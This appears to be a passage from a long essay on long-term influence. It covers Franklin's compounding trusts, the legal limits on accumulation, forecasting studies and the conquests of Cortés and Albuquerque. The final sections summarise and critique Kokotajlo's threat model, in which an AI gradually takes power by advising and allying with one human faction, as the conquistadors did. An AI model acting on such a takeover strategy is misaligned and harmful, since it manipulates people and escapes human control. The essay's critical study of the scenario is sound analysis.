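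Franklin was nearly right about the rate of interest over a century, but he badly misjudged how people would earn their living. The managers made their last loan to a tradesman in about 1886, by which time few young men served formal apprenticeships. In *The Franklin Trust*, Vierling (1923) observed that Franklin had assumed there would always be enough borrowers and had not foreseen that large manufacturers would replace small workshops.

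Lawsuits caused further delay. Franklin's descendants sued for the money, arguing in *Franklin's Estate* (1892), before the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, that the gift to Philadelphia had been void from the start. They lost, but a similar suit held up the division in Boston until 1894, as Swett explains in *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*. In 1903 a court ruled that Boston's aldermen, who had helped run the fund since 1822, had never had the authority to do so. Boston finally spent the first century's money on a trade school, which opened in 1908.

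The managers also left nearly all of the remaining fund with the one insurance company until about 1930, when they voted to move almost four fifths of it into other investments. In *City of Boston v. Curley* (1931), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed this but required the managers to decide on each new investment themselves.

### How much of Franklin's picture came about

Some borrowers became the useful citizens Franklin hoped for. Charles Wells, a bricklayer who borrowed $100 in 1808, became mayor of Boston in 1831. But a young man who had finished an apprenticeship and had two respectable people to vouch for him had good prospects anyway, and nobody knows how similar men fared without a loan.

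Later generations dropped Franklin's method but stayed fairly close to his purpose. Boston gave its final share to the same trade school, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*. Philadelphia first considered spending its $520,000 on a concert featuring Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, a panel recommended grants for school leavers who wanted to learn a trade. The Philadelphia Foundation's *Benjamin Franklin City Trust Fund* (2019) describes a fund that supports such training.

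Franklin's wishes also prevailed over living opponents. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature, with the agreement of Boston's council and mayor, tried to end the trust early and give the money to the trade school. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused, because Franklin had also intended a gift for people two hundred years after his death. The judges later advised that a 1977 bill to promise the money to Boston University was unconstitutional. Franklin had real power here, though over a small sum, because courts were willing to enforce his wishes.

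His wealth brought him no comparable power. Bell estimated that the original £2,000 had about the same purchasing power as $1 million in 1990. By that rough estimate, a dollar left in the Boston fund for two centuries would have gained about 1.8% a year in purchasing power. The American economy grew considerably faster, so even without the payout of the 1890s the fund would have become a smaller share of it. The patient household in the economic model comes to own everything because its wealth grows faster than other people's, but Franklin's wealth did not.

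### Thellusson's will and the legal limits on compounding

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and financier, tried to compound a fortune for his own descendants. In his will of 1797, he told trustees to keep buying land with the income from his estate until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. Only then could the heirs of the family's male lines inherit. Contemporaries feared that the estate would grow to tens of millions of pounds.

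The courts upheld Thellusson's will, but Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act of 1800, which in most cases prevented later wills from accumulating income for more than 21 years after a death. The Act left Thellusson's will in force, but the fortune did not grow as people had feared. According to Hansard, Sir James Scarlett told the House of Commons in 1833 that the trustees had saved less than £25,000 while the family had fallen into poverty. Scarlett was arguing for a bill to change the arrangements and had reason to make them sound bad.

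An older rule, the rule against perpetuities, already restricted such plans. Topham, in *The Rule Against Accumulation*, explains that this rule limits how long an owner can keep land from being freely sold, while the rule against accumulation limits how long income can build up at compound interest. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a will could leave the property's ownership undecided only for the lifetime of someone already living, plus 21 years. If that person was a baby who lived to 85, the limit was 106 years. Thellusson complied by tying his trust to the lives of descendants who were already alive, so Parliament needed a new rule to stop others from copying him. Franklin's funds could last longer because the law is more lenient towards charities.

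Legislatures have since relaxed these limits in some places. South Dakota abolished its rule against perpetuities in 1983, and several other American states have abolished theirs or now allow trusts to last for centuries. In England and Wales, a 2009 Act set a period of 125 years for most new trusts and let private ones accumulate income throughout. The Act normally limits accumulation by charities to 21 years, so a charitable fund like Franklin's is now harder to set up there than a family trust like Thellusson's.

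### The case for giving later

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the economist Philip Trammell argues that, under standard economic assumptions, philanthropists who care equally about people in all periods should in most circumstances invest most of their resources now and give much later. Most people want benefits sooner, so investors who are willing to wait earn a return, which a patient donor can use to help others. The case is strongest for a small donor, because other donors are already spending on present needs.

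Suppose investments return 5% after inflation, and the people a donor wants to help grow richer each year, so that an extra dollar does them 2% less good. Waiting a century then multiplies the good the donor can do by

(1.05 / 1.02)^100 ≈ 18.

However, at the Boston fund's return of 1.8%, waiting would do slightly less good than giving immediately. The argument depends on what a fund earns over a century after all its losses.

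*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists four reasons to give sooner: humanity may die out, someone may seize the money, the fund's managers may drift from its founder's values, and opportunities to do good may change. If such events have a 1% chance each year of making the fund worthless, the fund has a 37% chance of lasting one century and 13% of lasting two. In the example above, waiting a century would still do more than six times as much good on average, but the fund would probably become worthless before it did any.

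Franklin's funds faced milder versions of these dangers. HistoryNet reports that officials diverted large sums to Philadelphia's public debt and to favoured building projects in Boston. Opportunities also changed, as when Philadelphia opened a public waterworks in 1801, about ninety years before Franklin's fund could have paid for the water pipes he wanted.

Bouchard (2025) objects in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that a donor could give the money to poor people now and let them invest it in the same index fund. If they would rather spend it, they may have good reasons. A defender of waiting can reply that people give too little weight to their descendants, who have no say in the decision. That is a fair point on behalf of people not yet born, but a much weaker reason to overrule how someone wants to spend money over their own lifetime.

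### Why so few institutions save

Unlike a philanthropist, nations, religions and families can last for centuries. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why such groups do not save far more, since returns on investment have long been well above the rate of economic growth. A group with a long view could use those returns to buy influence over the future cheaply.

Hanson's first explanation is that genes still determine how patient people are. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so natural selection favours parents who value a benefit to a child about half as much as the same benefit to themselves. Halving the value over a 25-year generation implies a discount rate of about 2.8% a year. A commenter on the post objects that ageing explains impatience more simply, because people who save will be old when they spend the money.

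Alternatively, groups may have learned not to trust anyone with a large store of wealth or a grand plan. Hanson suggests that they put their efforts into converts, children, prestige and war because these are harder for officials to steal or mismanage. He favours the explanation that cultures are still learning to plan for the long term and have so far succeeded in only a few areas.

Franklin's and Thellusson's experience supports the explanation from mistrust, and shows that a growing fortune attracts heirs and legislators as well as thieves. It also makes the puzzle smaller, because Hanson compares economic growth with the returns that investments offer, while an institution keeps only what remains after bad debts, lawsuits and years when the money sat idle. Boston managed its fund better than Philadelphia for most of the first century, but even Boston's fund grew more slowly than the economy.

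Hanson sees winning converts as the clearest case in which groups already spend resources now to gain influence later. Franklin's example won at least one convert, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Franklin Foundation v. Boston* (1957), a manager of the Boston fund told Carnegie in 1904 that the proposed trade school lacked money, and Carnegie replied, "I'll match Ben Franklin". He sent $408,396, the same sum that the part of Boston's fund set aside for public works had taken more than a century to reach. Carnegie later credited Franklin as the inspiration for his giving, according to History News Network's *After His Bequest to Boost the Laboring Class*.

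## How well people have foreseen and planned decades ahead

Franklin predicted the growth of his money fairly well, but he did not foresee that the apprentices he wanted to help would disappear. Anyone acting on a vision faces the same difficulty, because they have to know which present choices lead towards it, and that depends on how the world changes in the meantime. Several researchers have checked old forecasts and plans to find out how well people manage this.

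### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous books of professional futurism. Kahn had been a nuclear strategist before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, and the book drew on five years of the institute's work.

Kahn and Wiener described their method in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. They began with thirteen trends they expected to continue, such as the growth of scientific knowledge, affluence and cities. They grouped events into 33-year periods from 1900 to see what kinds of change each period had brought, then projected population, output, energy and military strength forward. They called the result a "surprise-free" projection because it seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility. Such a projection can still be unlikely, since it only has to be more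 likely than each alternative taken separately.

The book also lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

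In computing and communication, about 80% of the forecasts were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and business computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The economist John Kay noticed the same division in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that anyone who had projected the past pace of change in transport, materials and medicine would have expected far more than happened. Even in computing, Kahn and Wiener expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central machine rather than own computers. They also expected East Germany to survive until 2000, as a Kirkus reviewer noted when the book came out.

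Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how confident the two forecasters had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list, which is ambiguous. But they also gave a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Those odds imply probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the forecasters must have given everything on the main list a probability above 83%. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident.

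Muehlhauser also pointed out that many of the forecasts were vague, that Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict the future, and that nobody had asked other experts the same questions in 1967. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 45% is a good score. For planning, the overconfidence matters more than the score, because a planner who knows that half of their forecasts will fail can prepare for those failures.

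One book is a small sample, but larger samples are hard to get. Many old forecasts are too imprecise to score, and others depend on figures no longer available, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. The organisation commissioned a follow-up study, which was also difficult to learn from.

### Bombs and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided these problems by asking forecasters precise questions and waiting to see what happened. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that, within 5, 10 and 25 years, each of about twenty countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders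 would change through secession, force or negotiation.

Tetlock and colleagues scored each answer by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The table also includes a tougher benchmark, which gives every case the percentage of cases in which the event occurred, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

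| Average squared error (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: true average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: true average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

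Specialists in nuclear weapons made clearly better forecasts than well-educated generalists, and their lead was largest at the longer horizons. For countries that declared a bomb within 25 years, specialists had put the probability at 72% on average and generalists at 52%. For countries that did not, specialists had put it at 9% and generalists at 13%. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

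*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, adopts the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation for why specialists have more of an advantage in forecasting nuclear proliferation than border changes. Building a bomb requires certain technology and a government that wants it badly enough to put up with sanctions, so a specialist can learn what to look for. Borders change for many different local reasons. Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suggested that generalists relied too much on the theory that threatened states will seek their own bomb. Consistent with this, generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and lower ones to India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that later declared they had nuclear weapons.

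This is evidence of foresight over 25 years, but it is limited. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists, and their success depends heavily on those three countries. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. When they extrapolated the trend in the errors, they found that after just over fifty years, forecasts about borders would be no better than answering 50% to every question.

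A single event could also have changed the ranking. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no nuclear weapons were used, and would have scored worse if any had been.

Debate does not seem to settle disagreements about the distant future. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records on short-range questions) discuss threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

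### AI forecasters at longer horizons

Tests of AI forecasters have mostly used short-range questions with yes-or-no answers. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the leading models of the time appeared to beat the crowd on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but did worse than a group of experts.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that a good short-range record can be a misleading guide to long-range forecasting. They showed 28 AI models the state of an empire-building game and asked them to forecast a range for quantities such as a civilisation's treasury and territory. At the shortest horizon, more capable models tended to forecast more accurately (the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67). At the longest, they tended to do worse (−0.42).

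The cause was growth that accelerated and then stopped. More capable models were better at spotting accelerating growth and projected it further, so the top of their range was far too high when the growth ended. The correlation was −0.62 in artificial epidemics of this kind, and +0.61 when the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop. Real measles records from American states between 1928 and 1962 followed the same pattern, with a correlation of +0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at twenty.

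A lack of information explains only part of the failure. Telling the models that the data were COVID-19 cases made the more capable ones more accurate again, but similar information about hyperinflation made no difference. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation, but its forecast still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

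These forecasts covered weeks, months or turns in a game, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting decades ahead. But Kahn and Wiener made much the same mistake when they projected the pace of past inventions forward. The failure didn't show up when Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts only on whether a quantity would pass a certain threshold, so it wouldn't show up in the usual yes-or-no tests either.

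### Sinick's search for successful plans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety, wanted to know whether people can take actions now that will predictably help decades later. It asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look for historical examples, and published the first findings as *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*

One of the three cases Sinick judged was that of the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who worked out more than a century ago how carbon dioxide warms the planet. Scientists still use his equation. But he was wrong about the two things a policymaker most needed to know: he greatly underestimated how quickly people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to be good for humanity. If governments had burned more coal on his advice, they would probably have done harm.

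The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the 1940s that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression. That had not happened by the time of Sinick's review, and Sinick thought Wiener had relied too much on one big idea and had not adjusted to new evidence. When a reader asked what evidence Wiener had ignored, Sinick could not remember any and partly withdrew the criticism.

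*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of population and natural resources, fared much better than Sinick expected. Its main claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if the use of resources kept growing exponentially. Sinick concluded that critics and defenders had both misrepresented it. People still disagree about what it predicted. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), quotes the book as expecting a collapse before 2010, although the same quotation puts the limits to growth up to a hundred years away.

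In these three cases, physical laws and carefully conditional claims held up better than predictions about how people would behave. That fits Tetlock's results, but three cases are too few to establish it, and MIRI drew no confident conclusions. MIRI had asked about planning, but all three cases are forecasts or warnings. Sinick looked at some actual plans but could not tell what difference they had made. For example, an economist said that a think tank the Ford Foundation had set up in India had prepared the officials who handled the country's 1991 financial crisis, but Sinick found nobody who could confirm this.

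Sinick and MIRI also picked the cases by hand, so it is hard to say how typical the cases are. One reader suggested studying every long-range prediction in some field instead. Another asked why they had left out Soviet five-year plans and peace treaties. The diplomats at Versailles in 1919 surely hoped to prevent another great war in their lifetimes, and failed. Those at Vienna in 1815 may have hoped for thirty to fifty years of peace between the great powers, and the next war on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars came almost a century later.

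### Steering without a good forecast

A forecaster tries to say what will happen, while a planner tries to make something happen. At the meetings behind *Toward the Year 2000*, the oceanographer Roger Revelle extended a trend to predict that the air would contain about 25% more carbon dioxide in 2000 than in 1900, and he was almost exactly right. To predict how much warmer the world would get, he needed to understand the climate, and his estimates ranged from a few tenths of a degree to three or four degrees. Choosing what climate to aim for was a separate question. The political scientist Paul Poast made a similar point about Tetlock's study. A government gains something from knowing that Iran has a 30% chance of declaring a bomb, but it would gain much more from knowing what would raise or lower that chance.

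People can also steer well with poor forecasts if they keep correcting their course. Suppose that chance events push a country off its intended path by about one unit a year, in a random direction. If its leaders choose a policy at the start and never change it, random pushes partly cancel out, and after 25 years the country will typically be

√25 = 5 units

from where they wanted it. Now suppose that they close half of the remaining gap each year. The typical distance then settles at

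√(1 / (1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 1.15 units.

Neither group of leaders foresaw any of the shocks, but the second group ended up more than four times closer to its goal. A vision can therefore be useful even to leaders who cannot predict events, because they can only correct their course if they have a goal definite enough to measure their distance from it.

Planners also have to stay in control and know which way their actions push. If they get the direction wrong, as Arrhenius would have done by recommending more coal, each correction takes them further from their goal. They must also be willing to change the plan while keeping the goal. Boston's managers did something like this when they moved Franklin's idle money into an insurance company. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the meetings behind *Toward the Year 2000*, wanted several pictures of the future because "a preoccupation with only one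 picture may foreclose alternative paths".

EUISS lists warnings that failed as predictions because people acted on them. Technicians fixed the computers that might have crashed on 1 January 2000, and governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A tally of correct predictions would count both warnings as errors, so it can underestimate how much foresight helps.

### Leaders, movements and luck

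Even a planner who knows what to do may lack the power to do it. In the review *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?*, Harris (2019) concluded that small groups of thoughtful people can, to a significant degree, push history in the direction they intend. Harris wrote it for the Sentience Institute, which tries to widen moral concern to include animals and so has reason to welcome that conclusion. But Harris also reported becoming more convinced of the role of chance while doing the research.

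Six conspirators waited for Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914. One threw a bomb that missed him, and four did nothing. The sixth, Gavrilo Princip, was able to shoot him only because of confusion over a change of route. Historians still disagree about whether the First World War would have happened without the assassination. In France before 1789, long-standing debts and a tax system that resisted reform made some sort of upheaval likely, but the revolution could have taken many different courses.

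The best case for deliberate influence is Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about the dangers of pesticides. Public concern and new laws followed within a few years. The charity evaluator that Harris cites estimated that Carson brought forward pesticide regulation and the modern American environmental movement by one to ten years. Harris found ten years unlikely, since growing wealth, student activism and visible pollution were also encouraging these changes.

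Organised movements succeed fairly often. The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged the status quo between 1800 and 1945, and found that 49% won new advantages for the people they represented. A later review by Katrin Uba found that about half of 244 movement organisations and parties had directly affected policy. Survivorship bias probably makes these figures too high for movements in general. They also include laws and concessions, which may do little to change the distant future.

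Outside conditions also matter a great deal. One analysis compared environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland, and found no case in which protest alone changed policy. The movements needed political allies or favourable public opinion. Movements can try to win both, but that takes longer and is harder to control than organising a march.

The clearest evidence that influence over the future differs from power over it comes from research on national leaders. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied how economic growth changed when leaders died. Growth changed more than usual around those deaths, with a variance 31% higher than normal, so leaders do make a difference. But the average change was almost exactly zero, because growth rose after some deaths and fell after others.

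## Cortés and Albuquerque: conquest by small forces

In the early sixteenth century, a few Spanish and Portuguese expeditions overcame societies that vastly outnumbered them. The strong form of the claim requires that a small group can win with far fewer resources, and these cases should show this if any do. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) uses them to argue that an AI system could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined.

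### Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in 1519 to conquer an empire he knew only from rumours. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who served under him, recorded 508 men, about 100 sailors and 16 horses at the first muster in *Chapter XXVI* of his history of the conquest. The Aztec empire had millions of inhabitants. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and may have held more than 200,000 people, though one modern historian puts the number at 60,000.

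Cortés had no authority to conquer anything. He disabled his ships so that his men could not retreat, then marched inland, fighting some of the peoples he met and allying with others. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, first fought him and then joined him. In November 1519 he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, where, according to the traditional account, he took the emperor Montezuma hostage and ruled through him. The governor of Cuba then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, defeated the newcomers near the coast and took the survivors into his army.

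While Cortés was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Montezuma died in the fighting, and historians disagree about who killed him. The plan to rule Mexico through a captive emperor had failed, and in the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fled the city by night with heavy losses.

Cortés regrouped among the Tlaxcalans and decided to return with a fleet. In the *Letters of Cortes*, he told the king that he had begun building thirteen brigantines, small warships that could control the lake. More than 8,000 local people worked every day for fifty days on a canal to launch them, according to the letter reproduced in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon*. That is at least 400,000 days of labour. On 28 April 1521 Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 archers and musketeers, and a little over 700 foot soldiers,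 who together could have supplied only about 45,000 days of labour in the same fifty days.

Kokotajlo estimates that about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous allies fought 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors in the final assault in May. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August. A small Spanish force began the war, but on these figures indigenous allies made up roughly 99% of the army that took the city.

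### The Indian Ocean ports

Afonso de Albuquerque had a more definite plan. Portuguese sailors had spent decades looking for a way round Africa before they found one in 1488, and Vasco da Gama reached India ten years later. In 1506, by Kokotajlo's account, Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade and to shut everyone else out of it. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515.

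Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and received more reinforcements from home than Cortés did, but Portugal had only about 1.5 million inhabitants, and some of his enemies had more cannon. Like Cortés, he relied on local help. Scammell (1980), in *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia in the Sixteenth Century*, describes how Albuquerque pressed everyone from dancing girls and musicians to mercenaries into service at Goa, along with war elephants. Scammell attributes European success in both Asia and Mexico largely to the skilful use of local conflicts, and gives little weight to theories that credit superior morale or a diet rich in meat.

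### Why Kokotajlo sees a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo was replying to people who thought that an AI starting in a laboratory, with little money and no army, would need almost god-like technology to defeat the rest of the world. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk Kokotajlo gave later that year, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror defeats rivals one at a time and offers a better "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. Each victory brings allies for the next battle.

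This explains how the starting numbers could matter so little. An army of 500 that doubles with each success passes 80,000 after eight successes and 200,000 after nine.

Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors needed only somewhat better weapons and somewhat better judgement about whom to fight, befriend or betray. The judgement came from experience, since the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, while the Aztecs had never dealt with invaders from overseas. When Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, he had already consulted Cortés, but the Incas had heard nothing of what happened in Mexico. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better.

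On this view, an AI could take power without fighting humanity. It could advise one human faction, help it win, and gradually become its real ruler, while obedient humans suppressed other humans. Several AI systems might do this even while competing with each other, since the conquistadors won while fighting among themselves.

These cases refute the idea that a group must be more powerful than all its opponents before it can take over. They are much weaker evidence about how often small groups succeed. Kokotajlo started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar conqueror from the same time and region, and found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching. But a search for great conquerors finds only those who won. When someone asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.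 Others met determined resistance. Juan Ponce de León, for example, died after local people attacked his attempted colony in Florida in 1521.

The comparison with AI also depends on Kokotajlo's suggestion that superior intelligence could replace experience of taking over the world, which he admits no AI would have. These conquests are no test of that suggestion, because the conquistadors were not more intelligent than the people they conquered.

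### Smallpox and steel

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease, which they considered the main cause. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, where people had no immunity to it, and by one estimate killed 40% of the Aztecs. Disease may have killed an even larger share of the Incas, who were also emerging from a civil war when Pizarro arrived.

Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no help from disease. He also argued that if a small force defeats a society 10,000 times its size after disease has destroyed 90% of that society's strength, it has still beaten the equivalent of an opponent 1,000 times its size, which is almost as remarkable. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps much less than 10% of its power, because its chain of command collapses, the survivors are ill or nursing relatives, and nobody tends the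 crops. The dispute is therefore about whether power falls in proportion to population or much faster.

Kokotajlo at first conceded that small forces might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this after reading three long histories. Before starting one of them, William Prescott's nineteenth-century account, Kokotajlo published predictions in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, and scored them afterwards. Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease, and possibly more than 50%, since he had controlled the capital for months before the epidemic, which also killed leading Tlaxcalans.

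The timing shows that smallpox did not get the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan. But they lost the city before smallpox struck it and retook it only afterwards. In the second campaign the Spaniards also had the brigantines and a larger alliance, so nobody can say how much the disease contributed. A threshold of 10% is also very low. If Cortés had only a one-in-ten chance without smallpox, he would have needed a great deal of luck to win.

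Prescott's history changed some of Kokotajlo's other views. The Aztecs had excellent intelligence about Cortés from the moment he arrived, so his information advantage was smaller than Kokotajlo had expected. But they had to learn about cavalry, cannon and night attacks by losing battles. Kokotajlo came to think that horses mattered more than steel armour, steel weapons and guns, and that the brigantines might have been indispensable.

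Historians also dispute whether the technological advantage was modest. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, call the contest in Mexico and Peru "deeply unequal" because the defenders had never faced steel weapons or handguns. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, compares a charging horseman with a lance to a Soviet tank. Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. That is a fair point about armour, but the Spaniards still had the advantage of horses.

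### Whose war was it?

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall argues that indigenous people saw the war as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. He goes further in his later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, and HistoryNet quotes him as calling Cortés "a mediocre captain" who managed to survive other people's war.

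Cañizares-Esguerra's 2019 review of Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* sets out the book's evidence. The Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital, including a detour to the city of Cholula, where the Tlaxcalans planned a massacre of local lords, who had recently deserted them for the Aztecs. The leaders of the various Spanish factions made the important decisions, and the final siege was a struggle between alliances of indigenous cities. Cortés had been a follower in the conquest of Cuba, and his later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly, which is hard to explain if he had an exceptional gift for strategy.

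Bernard Grunberg (2022) rejects much of this in a hostile review, *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*. Cortés asked his captains' opinions at critical moments but made the final decisions himself. Grunberg finds no source for the idea that two rival indigenous alliances fought the war. He also finds no evidence for Restall's figure of 60,000 people in Tenochtitlan, a number that makes the Tlaxcalans look like a closer match for the Aztecs. But he agrees that smallpox and thousands of allies were important. Cortés's contribution was to see early that many of the Aztecs' subjects were ready to rebel and build an alliance out of them.

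Grunberg adds that Cortés placed himself above this alliance as the representative of the Spanish king, Charles V. This may explain why no Mexican ruler came out on top by playing the Spaniards, who were also divided, off against each other, a failure that astonished Kokotajlo. Cities with old grudges had little reason to accept orders from one another, but they could all deal with an outsider who claimed to stand for a new authority.

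Allies still came and went according to who seemed likely to win. In *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies and Strategizes How Best to Deploy the Brigantines*, Cortés reports that the people of Xochimilco and some Otomí villages joined him during the siege and apologised for taking so long. In *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*, he complains that some of his allies had defected to the city. He was writing to justify an unauthorised war and had strong reason to exaggerate his control, so his admission that allies deserted him is more believable than his boasts.

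The Tlaxcalans had a clear aim and a much larger army than Cortés, and they knew the country well. They achieved their aim of destroying their enemies, and Spain afterwards treated them better than other indigenous peoples. But the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, leaving the Tlaxcalans under a stronger empire than the one they had helped to destroy.

### How far Portuguese power reached

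Albuquerque's campaigns are Kokotajlo's best answer to the objection that small forces won because of disease. Imperial & Global Forum's *Conquerors* (2016), a review of a book by Roger Crowley, also says that Albuquerque gained a stranglehold on Asian sea trade without the help of disease. But he conquered much less than Cortés did.

J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by winning local allies and, above all, deferring to powerful states elsewhere. In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman adds that they dominated the sea largely by default, since the region's major powers cared mostly about land. If so, Albuquerque succeeded partly because the strongest states nearby were not determined to keep what he wanted. European trading rights in Asia still depended on the goodwill of rulers such as the Mughal and Chinese emperors,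 according to Times Higher Education's article on *Empires of the Weak*.

Subrahmanyam and Parker give weapons more credit. Ships with heavy guns were critical to European success in Asia, and fortresses designed for artillery let small garrisons hold captured ports. But Asian armies also had firearms and steel swords, and the Portuguese in India often remarked that Asia was not like America. A force the size of Pizarro's could never have brought down the Mughal empire. Subrahmanyam and Parker conclude that a slight military advantage was decisive only against societies that had been isolated from such technology.

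Neither case has everything Kokotajlo's argument needs. Cortés helped to overthrow an empire, but he was aided by smallpox and fought people who had never seen a horse. Albuquerque had neither advantage, but he took a chain of ports rather than an empire. His success may still worry anyone thinking about AI, since a group that controls a few essential points can do great harm without ruling everything else.

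### Months of planning and generations of rule

Cortés looked only months ahead. He improvised an alliance, then a kidnapping, a retreat and a fleet, and took Tenochtitlan less than fourteen months after fleeing it. Unlike the Bolsheviks, who took over a state in 1917 with a new kind of society in mind, he wanted to put an existing empire under a different king. Nothing suggests that he saw further into the future than Montezuma, who also had a clear goal, to keep his throne. Cortés's advantage lay in coordinating peoples who had good reason to fight the Aztecs but had never combined to defeat them.

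The Spanish Crown did not need much foresight either. Grunberg explains that the Crown normally signed contracts with private adventurers, who raised the men and money and took the risks. It lost nothing if an expedition failed and shared the profits if one succeeded. Selection among adventurers partly took the place of a long-range plan, because the Crown could gain an empire without knowing in advance which of them would find one.

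The Spaniards gained control of Mexico slowly. At first they could not speak the local languages, so they governed through indigenous nobles and kept the existing system of tribute. Meanwhile, 90% of the population died in less than a century, according to The New York Review of Books. The Spaniards lived on indigenous labour and tribute, so this was a disaster for them too, and not the future they had pictured.

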